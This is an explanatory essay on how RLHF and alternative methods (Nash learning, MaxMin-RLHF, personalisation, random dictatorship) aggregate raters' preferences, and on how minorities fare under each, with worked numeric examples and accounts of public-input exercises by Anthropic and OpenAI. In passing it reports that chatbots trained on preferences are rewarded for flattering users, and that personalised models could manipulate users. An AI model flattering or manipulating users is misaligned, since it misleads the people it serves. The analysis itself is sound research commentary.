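Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a chatbot to help students apply to American universities, and most of its customers are rich. Most raters say they don't want to hear about the Pell Grant, a federal programme for students from poor families, so the chatbot stops mentioning it. If hearing about the grant makes each of 80 rich students one unit worse off and each of 20 poor students ten units better off, leaving it out is a net loss of 120 units for the students. This is the problem of intensity again, and the poor students are in the same position as the people who lived beside the road.

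Raters do reveal a little about how strongly they feel through how consistently they choose. In the Bradley–Terry model, people nearly always pick the better answer when the difference matters to them, but choose almost at random when it doesn't. Suppose an answer benefits each of ten people by one unit and leaves each of the other 90 worse off by a twentieth of a unit. If people are fairly sensitive to differences, the ten pick it 99 per cent of the time and the 90 pick it 44 per cent of the time, so it loses by only 51 to 49 instead of 90 to 10. It still loses, despite a net benefit of 5.5 units, because however much the ten gain from it, they can't pick it more than 100 per cent of the time.

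RLHF can reasonably be defended as a way to raise total welfare. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the scores rank answers by their average benefit if people's departures from the average are random in the same way for every answer. *Optimal Voting* (2026) reviews several encouraging studies of the Borda count, including a proof that it comes as close as possible to the highest total welfare in a large election if voters' benefits are independent and evenly spread. In simulations where people prefer options close to their own position, the Borda count usually produced much higher welfare than other voting rules.

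These results hold only if disagreement is scattered. The poor students violate this assumption because they all need the same information for the same reason, and a group that votes together on everything violates it even more.

Gölz and colleagues measured the worst case instead. They define a method's distortion as the highest average benefit any model could give people, divided by the average benefit they get from the model the method produces. A distortion of two means that people get half of what they could have had. Distortion depends on β, which measures how sensitive raters are to differences. When β is large and each person makes only one comparison, every possible method has a distortion of at least about β/2 in some cases. With β at 5, people could get only about 40 per cent of the possible benefit, whichever method the company used.

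RLHF does worse than this minimum of about β/2. Even without the penalty for drifting from the original chatbot, its worst-case distortion is at least about β. With the penalty, the worst case grows exponentially with β, and for some ways of choosing which answers to compare, it has no limit. Another method, Nash learning, achieves the minimum with or without the penalty.

These are the worst cases mathematicians could construct, so they do not show how much welfare is lost with existing chatbots. Together with the studies of average cases, they suggest that RLHF works decently when people differ in many unrelated ways but badly when one group has much more at stake than everyone else.

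Asking each rater for more than one comparison would help. If each rater compares only one pair, a company can't distinguish 100 people who don't care from 50 who love an answer and 50 who hate it, since both groups split evenly. Halpern and colleagues report that under certain conditions, two comparisons from each person are enough to work out how many people hold each set of preferences. A company could then pursue almost any goal, including protecting the worst-off, but it would have to choose that goal openly.

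### Whom the alternatives empower

The 60 and the 40 fare very differently under the alternatives researchers have proposed. The table assumes that everyone gets two units from their first choice, one from their second and none from their last.

| Method | Answer it gives | Benefit to each of the 60 | Benefit to each of the 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fit to all comparisons | B | 1 | 2 |
| Majority vote on each comparison first | A | 2 | 0 |
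| Nash learning | A | 2 | 0 |
| MaxMin-RLHF | A a third of the time, B two thirds | 1.3 on average | 1.3 on average |
| Following one person chosen at random | A 60% of the time, B 40% | 1.6 on average | 0.8 on average |
| Personalisation | A to the 60, B to the 40 | 2 | 2 |

Nash learning doesn't use the scores, but trains the chatbot until no rival chatbot's answers would beat its own more than half the time. When one answer beats every other by majority vote, as A does here, the trained chatbot always gives that answer if nothing holds it close to its original behaviour. When preferences go in a circle, it mixes the answers, so the three groups with the pasture would each get their favourite a third of the time. Voting theorists call this kind of mixture a maximal lottery.

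So the method with the best guarantee for the total can leave the 40 with nothing. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) makes the general point that Nash learning's guarantee covers the average user but not groups of users. It would protect a permanent minority no more than a referendum would.

Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues proposed MaxMin-RLHF in 2024 to protect such groups. It estimates a separate reward for each group of raters and trains the chatbot to do as well as possible for whichever group is worst off. In the example, the chatbot would give B twice as often as A, because any other mixture would leave either the 60 or the 40 with less. They reported that the method raised the win rate for minority groups' preferences by over 33 per cent compared with ordinary RLHF, without harming the majority.

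However, the method can let a tiny group decide. Suppose 99 people get ten units each from answer X and four from answer Y, while one person gets two from X and three from Y. If that person counts as a group, MaxMin-RLHF selects Y. Each of the 99 then gets six fewer units so that she can get one more. If the company counts only large groups, the method doesn't protect her. As with Calhoun's vetoes, the result depends heavily on who defines the groups.

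Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, propose a compromise that maximizes total welfare while limiting the harm to any person or group. Suppose each of the 60 got four units from A instead of two. A would then bring 240 units in total and B 140, so a company that cared only about the total would choose A and leave the 40 with nothing. If it had to give everybody at least one unit on average, it would give A half the time and B the other half, for a total of 190. MaxMin-RLHF is the extreme version, where the minimum is as high as possible. A moderate limit would stop the single person from overruling the 99 for the sake of one unit, while still protecting her from serious harm.

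They also study random dictatorship, in which the AI follows the preferences of one person drawn by lot. Nobody can gain by lying, because a person's report matters only if she is drawn, and then she gets what she asked for. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a single model can give everyone the same expected benefit as the lottery if people's preferences depend in a simple way on a shared list of features. The 40 do better under this method than under Nash learning. But it also gives a share of the influence to a person who wants to hurt everyone else, which is safe only if the company has already ruled out the worst requests.

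### Different answers for different people

Personalisation gives both groups their first choice. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, uses almost the same numbers as the example. If 60 per cent of raters prefer direct answers and 40 per cent prefer careful qualifications, an averaged model becomes direct and serves the 40 per cent badly. A personalised model can be direct with some people and careful with others, without serving the majority any worse. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) also supports this. It finds that RLHF works well when the goal is clear, but that training towards one fixed balance of goals loses value when people later turn out to want a different balance.

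Personalised models are the best solution when an answer affects only the person who asked for it, but they do not help when users' wishes conflict. If one person asks for help driving his neighbour out of town, giving each of them a chatbot that agrees with them does not resolve their conflict. Gârbacea also accepts that personalised models could trap people in their existing opinions or manipulate them, and would keep some safety rules the same for everyone.

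Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, would make such common rules the main goal. They think preferences are the wrong target even when everybody agrees, because people reward a chatbot for flattering them and repeating their mistakes. They argue that every AI should first be competent, accurate, honest and lawful, and should adapt to local values only within those limits. Accuracy and honesty would protect an unpopular group from popular lies about it. Lawfulness is a less dependable protection, since South Africa's government took the vote from Coloured citizens by law. Kazeev and Phan do not claim that every law is just, but they treat unjust laws as a separate problem, and that problem matters most to a persecuted minority.

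### Asking the public

All of these methods combine the preferences of whichever raters the company asks. Gârbacea writes that a few thousand people, mostly English-speaking, Western and educated, provide the preferences for models that billions use. Even a perfect majority vote among the raters would therefore let a small minority rule over the users.

Some companies have tried asking a broader public. In a 2023 experiment called Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, recruited about 1,000 American adults to help write a constitution, a list of principles for training a chatbot. Using Polis, an online discussion tool, participants cast about 38,000 votes on proposed principles and contributed 1,127 statements of their own. Polis sorted the participants into two groups with different opinions, and the organisers favoured statements that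 both groups supported. This resembles Calhoun's concurrent majority, except that participants' votes determined the groups.

About half of the public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's. The researchers trained one small model on the public's principles and another on the company's. The two did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, but the public's model showed less social bias. Anthropic later added only one principle from the 1,000-person exercise, on respect for disabled people's rights, to the constitution of its Claude 3 models.

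In August 2025, OpenAI published a larger exercise called collective alignment. More than 1,000 people from several countries ranked possible answers to questions on which people's values differ, and explained their choices. OpenAI compared the rankings with its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. The participants mostly agreed with the document. Where they did not, OpenAI changed some passages and declined or postponed other changes. It also released the data, so outsiders can check the rankings, but not how much they influenced any particular model.

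In both exercises the company chose the participants and the questions, turned the answers into rules, and kept the right to ignore them. Public input also reached only a small part of the process. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) list earlier decisions the public could help make, such as whether to build a system, what data to train it on and what goals to give it. They find that a small number of people still make most of these choices. Users who dislike the result can switch to another company's chatbot, but a different small group will have made the same kinds of decisions about that one.
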